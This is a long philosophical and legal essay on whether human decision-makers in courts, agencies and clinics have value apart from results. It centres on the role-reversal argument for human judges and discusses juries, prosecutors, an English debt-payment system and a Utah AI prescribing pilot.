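# Whether Human Judgment Has Value Beyond Its Results: Role-Reversal, Answerability, Dignity and Equality as Reasons for Human Decision-Makers

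## What is being asked: value apart from results

Courts, welfare agencies and clinics have begun to let computer programs make decisions about people that judges, officials and doctors used to make. Most of the debate is about how well the programs decide, including how often they err, whom the errors hurt, and how much time and money they save. Philosophers and lawyers have also asked whether a human decision-maker is worth having even where a machine would decide just as well. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) draws the same distinction between scholars who ask whether keeping people involved makes results safer or more accurate and those who ask whether it serves values unrelated to accuracy, such as legitimacy and dignity.

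Suppose an agency stops a man's disability payments and he appeals. A tribunal judge reads the file, applies the statutory conditions, finds that he does not meet them and dismisses the appeal with two pages of reasons. Now suppose a program reads the same file, applies the same conditions and issues the same two pages. The decision is correct in both cases, and the program would treat the next claimant with the same facts in the same way. The man cannot complain that the program made a mistake, was inconsistent or gave worse reasons than a judge would have. If he has any complaint left, it is that a program decided his case instead of a human judge. The dispute is over whether that complaint is sound and, if so, how much weight it should have.

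### Kinds of value and strengths of reason

A way of deciding has instrumental value because of what it produces, such as fewer wrongful refusals or a public more willing to trust the courts. It has intrinsic value if it is worth something apart from its results. Philosophers sometimes use "intrinsic" more narrowly, but in this debate it covers any value that is not instrumental. John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher at Oxford, gave two examples in an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. People support trial by jury even if a panel of experts would reach better verdicts, and they value governing themselves even if a benevolent dictator would govern better. In his view, "processes inherently matter too". Neither example is decisive, since a defender of results can answer that juries restrain overbearing prosecutors and that benevolent dictators seldom stay benevolent. But the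 examples show that people valued procedures for their own sake, or thought they did, long before machines could be considered as decision-makers.

Reasons also differ in strength. A pro tanto reason carries weight but can be outweighed, while a conclusive reason settles the matter regardless of other reasons. The philosopher James Moor (1979) discussed a pro tanto reason, without using the term, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* He considered the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. People enjoy deciding things for themselves, and a computer that chose which shoe to put on first in the morning would make life worse. But if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting it diagnose, even if people wanted to keep the task.

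Suppose a program gets 20 of every 1,000 benefits appeals wrong and a human tribunal gets 50 wrong. Anyone who thinks human judgment has intrinsic value must decide whether that value justifies 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000, many of which will leave somebody without money that the law entitles them to. A person can answer no for benefits appeals and yes for murder trials, and still think human judgment has intrinsic value in both.

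### The equal-results case

To test whether human judgment has value beyond its results, philosophers imagine a machine that decides at least as accurately and consistently as a person. In this equal-results case, they ask whether anything of value is lost when the machine replaces the person.

Defenders of human judgment also argue from this case because a defence based on machine error weakens each time the machines improve. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, a study of construction disputes in English law, accepts that misread evidence and invented authorities are serious problems but expects them to pass, which would make an argument based on them a "short-lived objection". Lord Justice Birss (2024) drew a similar lesson from history in *Future Visions of Justice*, a speech he gave as Deputy Head of Civil Justice in England and Wales. He said that arguing that machines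 will never manage some information-processing task "is usually a mistake", and that the argument has to be that a system of justice needs people at its heart.

Birss went on to give public trust as a critical consideration. Trust is a result, though, and users of the method are not always careful enough about this. A machine could match a judge case by case and still leave losing parties angrier or citizens less willing to obey. An objection based on these effects would be instrumental, even though it would still apply if the machine were as accurate as the judge. Isolating intrinsic value requires holding these effects equal too, and asking whether anything would be missing if nobody trusted the courts less or felt worse.

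"Equally accurate" is harder to define for some decisions than for others. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, where a record of correct and incorrect decisions settles how good the decision-maker is, from decisions under fuzzy standards, where people cannot easily classify a decision as correct or incorrect. A bet on a horse has a clear standard. A professor's grades are closer to the fuzzy end, and one evaluates them by checking the professor's justifications. Eligibility for a benefit often has a fairly clear standard, so it is easy to say what equal results would mean. A prison sentence cannot be checked against a known correct answer, so equal accuracy has to mean something like offering justifications as good as a competent judge's. Some opponents of machine judgment deny that a machine can offer justifications in the relevant sense at all.

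### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and the first exchange

The modern debate goes back to 1976, when Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In a passage that David Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may even be correct, but argued that "they ought not be given such tasks". He thought the limits on computers were ethical and would hold whatever engineers might achieve. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) reminded his critic that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, so his objection is already close to one that applies even when a computer's results are as good as a person's.

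Weizenbaum's reasons for the "ought" were mixed. One was that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, which would no longer be an objection if somebody found out how. Another was that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world differently from a human being, so its intelligence must remain alien to some range of human affairs, and even its correct decisions would rest on bases that no one should accept. He also feared that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects and would spread an image of humanity "prohibitively costly to human culture". Damage to patients' self-image and to a culture are results, though unusually broad ones. He came closer to an intrinsic objection when he complained about alien bases and when he claimed that being treated as less than a whole person is itself dehumanising.

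John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had written a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, and the two men traded replies in April 1976. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that computers cannot understand human affairs because their experience differs from ours. He cited people without sight, hearing or speech who arrive at views of the world much like everyone else's. They also disagreed about therapy. Weizenbaum had remarked that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms both the patient and the surgeon. McCarthy replied that an operation which destroys essential parts of a personality is not a cure. On his view, Weizenbaum's objection becomes an ordinary claim that the treatment fails, once a good outcome is described fully enough.

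McCarthy also wanted a criterion. Weizenbaum had called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy asked how a graduate student was to know whether his research was obscene, and whether a psychiatric program would be immoral if it had passed medicine's customary tests for efficacy and side-effects. (He had no such program to recommend, and thought work on one premature.)

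The lobotomy reply is a good answer to any objection based on harm to the patient, but it has no force against one that would remain after every effect on the patient had been counted. Weizenbaum, however, had not clearly separated that kind of objection from the rest. The demand for a criterion has lasted better. Tasioulas, who describes the right to a human decision as one manifestation of Weizenbaum's thesis, concedes that the right cannot cover every decision and that the hard part is working out which ones it does.

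Lawyers soon joined in. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, used the prospect of a computer replacing a judge to test the implications of advances in legal theory. Two years later Moor gave an early statement of the view that only results count. On Moor's reading, Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. Moor argued that an informed outsider can decide well. A visiting physician may treat the members of a community better than any of them could, and a computer may be very competent at decisions about bacterial infections without ever having one. Moor concluded that people should regard computer decision-making "instrumentally" and ask in each situation whether it serves their goals better than the alternative. The only decisions Moor would permanently bar computers from making were those about what our basic goals and values should be. Moor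 added that people remain responsible for asking how the machine's competence has been shown and why it is better to use it.

Moor uses the example of the physician to answer a doubt about competence. Patients have little to object to in a foreign doctor who treats them well, but people may object to a good deal about a foreign governor, even one who rules them well. Much of the later case for human judgment builds on that difference, because it concerns who has the standing to decide rather than who is competent.

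### Two systems in use

Both of the following arrangements already let a machine take a first decision about a person, one in a court and one in medicine.

In England and Wales, people can bring debt claims through Online Civil Money Claims. A defendant who admits the debt may ask for time to pay and fills in a form about their means. Birss described how a member of the court staff previously read the form, applied a formula from a sheet of paper and drew up an order for weekly payments. A computer now applies the formula. The staff had no discretion, so the change is about as close to a real equal-results case as one could hope to find, though the results improved somewhat. The designers discovered that different parts of the court system had accidentally been using two slightly different formulae. They chose one, and the rule-makers annexed it to the rule that governs the service, the Ministry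 of Justice's *Practice Direction 51R*, so that debtors could read it for the first time. Under both systems, anyone dissatisfied with the order can apply to a judge, who has free discretion to reconsider it. Meliniotis describes the same arrangement in 2026.

Removing the clerk took a human being out of the process, but the clerk had exercised no judgment over debtors. Only someone who values the mere presence of a person, rather than human judgment, has reason to object. Birss knew of no difficulty that the change had caused and said it had attracted very little comment, but this is weak evidence either way because the procedure is so obscure.

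The recourse to a judge is more revealing because both kinds of value support it. A judge can catch hardship that the formula misses, and also gives the debtor someone to put their case to. If the formula became so good that no judge ever had cause to change an order, the hearing would waste time and money on the instrumental view, unless it helped public trust, but would still have some value on the intrinsic view.

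The second arrangement began in Utah in October 2026, when the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adult patients verify their identity, give informed consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles; in 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription. Human review then loosens in stages:

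| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly; a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

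To move up a stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and obtain the state's written approval. The pilot runs for twelve months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), in which the state relaxes certain rules for the company without endorsing its technology.

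The published targets measure results. The benefits that officials hoped for from an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, were also results. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page lists lighter workloads for clinicians, steadier refills and wider access. That pilot met resistance, and the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. If a doctor's decision has only instrumental value, the staged design is close to a model of how to proceed, since supervision is reduced as evidence of good performance comes in. If it has intrinsic value, 95% agreement with physicians cannot show that patients have lost nothing. The loss may still be small, because acne patients choose the service, can message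 a physician at any time and are not having their conduct judged, whereas the English debtor receives a court order. A reason for wanting a human judge therefore need not be a reason for wanting a human prescriber, even though Weizenbaum put judges and psychiatrists in one sentence.

Those who believe that human judgment has value apart from its results give four reasons. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue from role-reversal that the person who judges should be someone who could have been the person judged, had a few facts of life been different. The argument from answerability is that someone must be able to take responsibility for a decision and justify it to the person affected when asked. The argument from dignity is that whoever decides about people must give proper weight to the fact that they are persons, which a machine cannot do. Defenders of social equality fear that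 a machine with power over people would make them inferiors in a way that fellow citizens holding the same office would not. Aziz Huq and Eugene Volokh defend different forms of the opposing view, that societies should choose their decision-makers by results alone. Supporters of this view disagree about whether machines or people who oversee machines get better results.

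## The argument that judges should be people who could have been judged

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez of the University of Connecticut and Stephen Henderson of the University of Oklahoma developed the role-reversal argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They accept that people can still use intuition and experience to catch errors of interpretation that machines miss, including disastrous ones. But they expect this defence of human judges to "wear thin" as the technology improves, so they look for one that does not depend on accuracy.

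The argument rests on role-reversibility, the idea that the judge and the person on trial could have changed places. It requires that judges be subject to the same process and penalties they impose on others, which is called reciprocal vulnerability, and that the person on trial be someone who could have been the judge.

A juror in a drunk-driving trial drives too, so the police could stop her next month and she would face the same court and the same penalties. The defendant might have received a jury summons that week instead of a criminal charge. Either half of the condition can fail without the other. If a king hears cases but no court can try him, he could never face the penalties he imposes. Magistrates who all come from a hereditary nobility may be fully liable under the law they apply, but a peasant they convict could never have been a magistrate.

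Role-reversibility can also be a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is to count the contingencies that separate the two roles, with fewer making them more reversible. A juror and a defendant may differ only in that one was summoned and the other arrested. A career judge also has a law degree, years of practice and an appointment, so the judge's position is less reversible than the juror's, but still reversible. No plausible change of circumstances would put today's sentencing software in the defendant's position. The measure is rough because nobody has a rule for counting contingencies or for deciding which facts about a person are contingent enough to count. But it ranks jurors above judges and judges above machines, and the argument depends on little more than this ranking.

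### Fellow feeling and self-rule

A judge who could have been the defendant has reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I". The legal scholar Frank Pasquale reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in *Empathy, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2019). He quotes its claim that role-reversibility is necessary for decision-makers to "take the process seriously" and to respect how grave a decision looks to the people it affects.

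Taken alone, this could be a claim about results, since jurors who feel the gravity of a verdict presumably attend more closely to the evidence. A machine that was already more accurate than they are would gain nothing from the feeling. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson insist, however, that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it does not improve accuracy. If humans and machines produce equal results, that has to mean there is value in someone having felt the gravity of the decision, whatever the decision was. Perhaps there is, but human judges with heavy caseloads may not feel much of it either.

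Their other claim is about democracy and does not depend on what anyone feels. They argue that citizens of a democracy are collectively responsible for judgment, rather than waiting in awe for an oracle to pronounce on them. The person judging, who could have been any of us, should be able to say that the decision reflects constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that somebody else happens to be the one who must answer to them in this case. The person on trial should be able to say that the process is one "we exercise ourselves", and that somebody else happens to be carrying it out. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's citizens, who rule and obey in turn. On this view, when a community convicts someone, it convicts one of its own members, under rules and through a process that belong to all of them.

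A judge's feeling for the defendant does not always go together with self-rule. A bored juror who never pictures himself in the dock still belongs to the community that is judging itself, while a foreign governor may feel deeply for the people he sentences without their governing themselves through him. If a machine could match a judge's verdicts exactly, self-rule would be the better reason to keep the human judge, because the machine would still be no more a member of the community than the governor is.

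### From making rules to applying them

Most people already expect something like role-reversal from rule-makers, and they object when legislators exempt themselves from a tax or a lockdown. Two of the best-known modern theories of justice and morality include a related idea in their tests for rules.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own class, race, sex, talents or religion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they would have to care how the principles treated every position in society, since any of them might turn out to be their own. T. M. Scanlon asks instead which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and allows objections based on what he calls generic reasons. As Suikkanen explains in *Contractualism*, these arise from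 the burdens of living under a principle, such as physical harm, poverty or loss of free choice, and do not depend on anyone's personal tastes.

Rawls and Scanlon were both looking for a way to justify principles, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that applying a rule to a particular person calls for role-reversal as much as making the rule does. In their two imagined speeches, the judge speaks of constraints the community shares, while the person on trial speaks of a process it shares. If citizens wrote their laws together but let an outside power decide who had broken them, the defendant's speech would therefore be false, even though the judge's might still be true.

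Rawls gives this extension less support than one might expect. In his scheme, people first choose principles, then a constitution, then laws, and only at the fourth stage do judges and administrators apply the laws to cases. *The four-stage sequence* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, describes how he gradually thins the veil so that people know enough about their society to choose institutions that suit it. By the last stage the veil has to be gone, because a court cannot hold a trial without knowing who the defendant is and what the defendant did. This matters little to Rawls because, in his account, fairness depends on the rules, and a society is just if its members would have agreed, through this series of imagined choices, to "the general system of rules which defines it".

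Role-reversibility can be read as a substitute for Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls's parties are impartial because they do not know who they are. A juror knows that she is not the defendant, but also knows that she might have been. Role-reversibility requires a decision-maker who could really be judged, whereas the veil is a thought experiment that Rawls held anyone can enter at any time by reasoning without the forbidden information. If imagined exposure is good enough for choosing the first principles of a whole society, proponents of role-reversibility need to say why a shoplifting trial requires real exposure. They can answer that Rawls's parties choose principles and exercise no power over anyone, whereas a court sends an actual person to prison. That is a fair answer, but it comes from their own view of democracy and draws little on Rawls.

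Scanlon's view supports the argument even less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he uses no veil of ignorance, so people know their own circumstances, and they take account of others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon calls such justification "interactive" because the strength of one person's objection depends on the opposing reasons of people in other positions. He recalls once questioning whether Rawls's device, in which people consider others because they might turn out to be those others, adequately represents the idea. The same doubt applies to "there but for the grace of God". A judge can owe the defendant a justification, and give a good one, without any prospect of ever being in the defendant's position, so if such justification is what matters, the judge doesn't need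 to be exposed to the penalty.

### The argument in steps

Reduced to its premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens should be collectively responsible for the coercive decisions they live under, so that these decisions are constraints they impose on themselves.
2. Citizens impose a decision on themselves only if the people who make it and the people who bear it could change places.
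3. This is true of decisions that apply a rule to a case as well as of decisions that make a rule.
4. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer a penalty, so it cannot change places with a defendant.
5. When a machine judges a defendant, therefore, citizens are not imposing the judgment on themselves, and something of value is missing even if the judgment is correct.

Few democrats will dispute the first premise, though someone who rates governments purely by their performance will. The fourth is true of every machine now in use. The second is more contestable, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues against it that role-reversal serves ends that a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. But the argument depends most on the third premise, the extension from making rules to applying them. Without it, a country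 with an elected parliament and fully automated courts would satisfy the other premises, and its citizens could say that they ruled themselves.

### "Let people write the rules and machines apply them"

Someone might object that citizens govern themselves by choosing their laws, and that a machine that applies those laws faithfully is only an instrument of their will, as a speed camera is. One reply is that the same reasoning would allow machines to make the laws too. Citizens could choose broad aims, such as safety and fairness, and leave a machine to write the statutes that best served those aims. That machine would also be carrying out their will. If so, anyone who objects to a machine legislature cannot defend a machine court on these grounds.

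The reply works against an objector who relies only on the citizens having authorised the machine. Citizens could authorise a machine legislature as easily as a machine court, and parliaments already delegate much rule-making to agencies. If human approval one level up is enough to make a decision the community's own, the objector can repeat the argument at each higher level, until the citizens have decided only that they want to be governed well.

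Other objectors can consistently accept machine courts and reject machine legislatures. James Moor, for instance, barred computers only from deciding what our basic goals and values should be. Writing laws constantly involves choosing between goals and values, while applying them need not. A parliament that writes detailed rules can also watch how the machine applies them and amend the ones that turn out badly. Citizens who had given up both jobs would have only their broad aims to guide corrections. Someone who cares only about results may accept both machine courts and machine legislatures, in which case the reply does not work against them.

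All this assumes that the rules settle the cases. Sometimes they do. When a computer in the English courts turns a debtor's income and outgoings into a weekly payment, the rule-makers have already made every choice. But suppose a statute sets a longer sentence for assault with a "dangerous weapon", and a man has kicked somebody while wearing heavy boots. The legislature did not say whether a boot is a weapon. Whoever decides that it is adds a little to the law on how serious such violence is, and the defendant gets a longer sentence as a result. Criminal law is full of words like this, including "reasonable", "reckless" and "intent to harm". Pasquale describes an ideal, attractive to many legal scholars, of rules so clear and detailed that they specify when they apply. If anyone achieved it, the people who wrote the rules would in effect have decided every case in advance. But a program that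 learned from thousands of past verdicts how to classify boots would have worked out the finer rules for itself, which is very close to the machine rule-making that the objector wanted to avoid.

The reply therefore succeeds in part. The more a rule leaves open, the more applying it resembles legislating, and the stronger the case for requiring of judges whatever we require of lawmakers. The third premise looks sound for a verdict on reasonable force or a decision about the length of a sentence, but weak for the debt formula. It would be hard to persuade a debtor that the clerk who used to do the arithmetic was taking part in self-government. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can accept this, since their subject is judgment, but their argument then covers fewer official decisions than the contrast between humans and machines would suggest.

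### The criminal jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the American criminal jury as their model. They argue that role-reversal explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for preserving it, though they do not claim that juries were created for that purpose, at least not in any strong sense. They allow that jurors may have the folk wisdom people often praise them for, a better sense of right and wrong than a judge's, but they care more that jurors respond to the task "as humans, not as officials". A juror who will be back at an ordinary job next week has to decide whether a stranger from the same town goes to prison. They think that even where a judge would have reached the same verdict, using a jury recognises the human toll of judging and makes the trial "a democratic act".

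The US Supreme Court requires states to draw criminal juries from a fair cross-section of the community. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), it overturned a man's conviction because the state left women off its jury lists unless they had asked in writing to serve. The defendant did not have to show that women would have acquitted him. Role-reversal explains this rule more directly than its results do, because a law that keeps half the population off juries creates a class of people who can be tried but cannot serve as jurors. The rule can also be explained by its results, since a jury with more varied experience may notice more, and the Court itself mentioned public confidence.

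The same reasoning counts against parts of current practice. The cross-section rule applies to the pool from which jurors are drawn, not to the twelve who are seated. Federal law also excludes people with felony convictions unless their civil rights have been restored, so the people with the most experience as criminal defendants are among the least able to serve as jurors. Non-citizens can also be tried by a jury but cannot serve on one. Anyone who values juries because of role-reversal has reason to want these exclusions narrowed.

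Jurors meet the other half of the condition because they remain subject to the criminal law they apply. Judges meet it too, since prosecutors can charge a judge who drives drunk. Juries have an advantage over judges in how easily the defendant could have been the one judging, because a juror needs only a summons and no special training.

Role-reversal may also help to explain the limits on a defendant's power to waive a jury. In federal court, a defendant who would rather be tried by a judge needs the agreement of both the prosecution and the court. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives defendants no right to insist on trial by a judge alone. People can usually turn down a protection, so this rule makes more sense if the community also has a stake in who does the judging than if juries exist only to protect defendants. The Court's opinion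 is weaker evidence for role-reversal than the rule itself, because it relied partly on a reason about results: the government's interest in bringing its cases before the tribunal considered, under the Constitution, most likely to produce a fair result. Some states let defendants waive a jury without the prosecution's consent.

Defendants can also avoid a jury by pleading guilty. In recent years about 90% of federal defendants have done so, and only about 2% have gone to trial. Role-reversal gives a reason to regret this even if every plea is accurate, because the community now processes its members' admissions instead of judging them. But the decline of jury trials is also a problem for the argument. Americans have let them dwindle to a small fraction of cases without much protest and without concluding that they no longer live in a democracy. Either they have failed to notice a serious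 loss, or reversible judgment matters less to self-government than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson believe.

### Prosecutors and defence lawyers

Where trials are rare, prosecutors settle most cases by deciding whom to charge and what plea to offer. In *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?* (2019), Henderson tested the argument on prosecutors and defense lawyers. He assumed machines at least as intelligent as people in every area of thought, and asked whether either job involves any decision that a human should make for reasons other than results.

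Henderson found no reason in democratic theory to insist on human defence lawyers, because a defence lawyer owes loyalty to one client alone, within the law, and advocates rather than judges. The practical case for machines is strong, because many defendants have overworked lawyers, and some have no lawyer at all at a bail hearing that may decide whether they keep their jobs. Henderson thought a robot might even be better at defending a client it believed guilty, because it might not feel the anguish that some human lawyers do. The only obstacle he saw was that judges and juries might hold a robot lawyer against the client, and he hoped this prejudice would not last long.

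Prosecutors are different because they also judge. American criminal law is so broad that prosecutors must decline many cases they could win, and courts rarely review a decision not to charge. Henderson concluded that the prosecutor acts as a preliminary judge and jury, and that there is some intrinsic reason to keep a person in the role. The possibility of a later jury trial does not help much because, he argued, people need protection against prosecution itself as well as against conviction.

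He sketched some ways of combining human and machine judgment. A charge might require approval from both a human prosecutor and a machine. Or the prosecutor's approval might be enough, but the prosecutor would have to publish written reasons whenever the machine recommended against charging. Prosecutors might also have to explain why they declined a case that the machine recommended bringing.

The exercise shows that valuing role-reversal is different from generally preferring human company. Henderson says he would pay a good deal never to see a human doctor or dentist again. He also weighs the intrinsic loss against the gains, and tentatively suggests that replacing human prosecutors might be worth it, given how much machines could improve on the present system and that a judge or jury would still make the final decision.

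In their joint article, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose their principle for democracies. A theory of democratic equality gives the subject of an absolute monarch little help in choosing between the monarch's judges and the monarch's machines. They also accept the arguments from machine error as valid now and possibly for another generation of AI. Henderson's treatment of prosecutors shows that they are offering a pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh.

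### Robot judges and robot defendants

Surprisingly, the position gives no special weight to being human. Henderson accuses Milan Markovic, who has argued against replacing lawyers with intelligent machines, of something close to speciesism, by which he means preferring human decisions merely because humans make them. On this view, machines should not judge because they cannot change places with the defendant. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson therefore say that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants.

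This is a smaller concession than it seems. Switching off a faulty program, or fining the company that owns it, would not make the program a defendant in the sense the argument requires. Henderson wrote that the machines must "interchangeably" occupy the roles of judge and judged, which suggests a single system in which a robot might try a person one day and face a jury of people the next. The machines would also need consciousness, whatever that turns out to be, because a machine that experienced nothing could not reason from the thought that it might have been the defendant. Henderson says that if human consciousness is a fiction people maintain about themselves, it will be enough for machines to maintain the same fiction, but if it is something more, they must have that too. As a philosophical materialist, he is cautiously optimistic that they will. He is less sure about the law they would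 face, since doctrines about guilty acts and guilty minds developed around human brains and may not suit an entirely different kind of intelligence.

Pasquale agrees that judges should be people who could have been judged, but he extends the argument to human dignity, which he thinks the robot judge challenges. Courts and agencies have enormous power over people, he argues, and owe them a hearing before someone who can grasp, "on a visceral level", the boredom and violence of prison, the need that follows the loss of benefits, or the shame of being found liable. He complains that the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* test for how much procedure the government owes a claimant has often left out the effect of abbreviated procedures on the claimant's dignity. He also cites the principle from *Morgan v. United States* that whoever hears a case must decide it, and infers that keeping people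 in the courtroom merely to gather data for a machine is not enough. He argues that authoritarian governments are keen on automated judgment because they want law to place the authorities above the citizens, whereas the rule of law requires anyone who dispenses justice to be subject to it as well.

Pasquale would also be much harder to satisfy about robot defendants. A robot might look remorseful on its way to jail, but he would call that a simulation of human emotion and "not the thing itself", because he thinks emotion belongs to creatures with bodies like ours. If he is right, no machine will ever meet the condition that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson set, and their openness to robot judges has no practical effect. If he is wrong, a machine that could suffer in prison would remove much of his objection as well as theirs. They disagree about what minds can be made of, which neither jury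 law nor democratic theory can settle. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) have since added that reversible roles make room for mercy, which they believe nobody can automate, even in principle.

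## Objections to the role-reversal argument, and the appeal to mercy

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that role-reversibility is an ideal of democratic government, and that democracies need it as long as people do the judging. The objection is that this ideal is formal, meaning that it concerns how a system arranges its roles, and that it matters because of the substantive ends it serves. If AI judges could achieve those ends in another way, a democracy might no longer need it. Similarly, when two children share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, because a child who did both would take the larger piece. They would not need this rule if a machine that never ate cake cut equal slices for them.

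Whether courts, like cakes, can be judged by their results alone depends on what courts are meant to achieve, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's 2019 argument suggests several aims. Restraint is the easiest of these for a machine to secure. People who will never face a penalty may impose it too readily, and being subject to the same law discourages them. A program doesn't benefit from immunity or have friends to protect. The company that built it may do both, so the danger shifts to the company, but citizens can address that by ensuring that its executives are tried under the same system as everyone else.

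Another goal is for decision-makers to take the process seriously. A machine can read the thousandth file as carefully as the first, which few judges can do. But a machine without feelings cannot sense how grave the decision is, which is a shortcoming if having that sense matters for its own sake.

Self-rule is the hardest to secure by other means, and the best reply to Ebrahimi Afrouzi starts from it. Cutting and choosing is a means to equal slices, but judging one another may be part of self-rule itself. If a program correctly predicted each citizen's vote from their records, and the government seated the predicted winners instead of holding the election, the right candidates would take office but the citizens would not have elected them. Similarly, replacing a jury with a machine that returned exactly the verdict the jury would have returned might take away part of citizens' self-rule.

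This reply works only if judging is more like voting than like building roads, which citizens leave to contractors without feeling any less self-governing. The Netherlands, which few people would call undemocratic, has no juries and leaves verdicts to professional judges. This shows that self-rule is possible without jurors, but not that it is possible without human judges, since Dutch judges are still citizens. The objection therefore refutes the claim that role-reversal is a safeguard, but not the claim that it is part of self-rule. It is also not a defence of AI judges, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) opposes in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* on the separate ground that their decisions lack a normative rationale.

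### People who could never change places

Some ordinary trials do not easily satisfy role-reversibility. In the United States, a non-citizen who returns without permission after deportation commits a federal crime, one of those that federal prosecutors charge most often. Federal jurors must be citizens, so none of them can commit it. Defenders of role-reversibility could reply that citizenship is contingent, since any juror might have been born in Honduras, but by that reasoning a court of hereditary nobles also passes the test, because any noble might have been born a peasant. It is better to require only that jurors be liable to criminal prosecution in general, rather than to this particular charge, since no juror could commit every crime in the code anyway.

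That repair works poorly when the defendant is a foreigner. A citizen on the jury has little reason to think "there but for the grace of God" about a crime that only foreigners can commit. The appeal to self-rule does not help the defendant either, because a community that convicts a foreigner is not convicting one of its own members. Until the law lets long-settled immigrants serve as jurors, the argument implies that the people with the least political voice also have the weakest claim to a human judge, a conclusion its defenders would hardly welcome.

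The minimum age for jurors is less of a problem for the role-reversal argument than a lifelong ban on jurors with felony convictions. Some states allow prosecutors to try a fourteen-year-old in an adult court, and no fourteen-year-old can sit on a jury. But the roles reverse over a whole life, because every juror was once fourteen and the defendant will probably be old enough to serve in a few years. Under a lifelong ban, someone convicted at nineteen may spend sixty years liable to be judged with no prospect of serving on a jury.

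Companies also stand trial, and no juror could have been a company. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) notes that states recognise the rights of natural persons but do not create them, whereas they create corporate persons and have some discretion to dissolve them. Role-reversal therefore gives a company as such no claim to a human judge. That seems right when the company faces a fine for filing its accounts late. But if a prosecution could put thousands of employees out of work, the penalty falls partly on people who could have been jurors, so role-reversal again gives a reason to want a human judge.

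The hardest case is a society divided by class and race. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed criminal sentencing in Norway and found that poorer defendants received substantially longer sentences than richer ones, and that older judges were particularly harsh on defendants with a migration background. All of these judges are liable under the law they apply, so they meet that half of the condition on paper, but this evidently did not make them treat rich and poor alike.

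### What a merely possible reversal is worth

If a judge will almost certainly never stand trial for burglary, the mere possibility of it gives a burglar little protection. A judge's personal experience with defendants may give more. The political scientists Harris and Sen studied judges who had once been public defenders, lawyers paid by the state to represent poor defendants. In some instances, these judges gave prison sentences about 16 months shorter. Those who had worked longer as public defenders tended to be less punitive, which suggests to Harris and Sen that they learned something from the work. Harris and Sen found a similar but weaker pattern among judges who had done criminal defence in private practice.

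A former public defender is no more exposed to prosecution than a former prosecutor. They differ in how much they know about defendants' lives, or perhaps in what sort of person chooses each job. Either way, role-reversibility itself does not explain the gap. A machine might even acquire some of that knowledge, since developers could train it on the files of every public defender in the country.

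The possibility that judge and defendant could trade places is more convincing as a way of honouring defendants than as a way of protecting them. It means that nobody in the courtroom is above the law, and a defendant can reasonably care about that even if nobody else there will ever face a charge. People who will never run for office can value the right to run for a similar reason. But that right would honour very few people if only the rich could use it. Likewise, if nearly all of a city's judges grew up in five neighbourhoods and nearly all of its defendants grew up in five others, telling a defendant that he could have been the judge would be close to mockery.

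A machine court would deprive that defendant of an honour he does not yet have, but which the city could still give him by recruiting judges and jurors from his side of town. So the worth of role-reversibility depends on how far a society has made the reversal a real possibility. In a badly divided society, role-reversibility is mainly a reason for reform.

### What would make a machine eligible

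Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once there are robot defendants. Recent work on AI rights helps clarify what such a defendant would be. Alexander and Simon ask what American law should do if a future AI system qualified as a natural person. The usual criteria are sentience and the capacity for self-governance. They think today's language models do not qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would.

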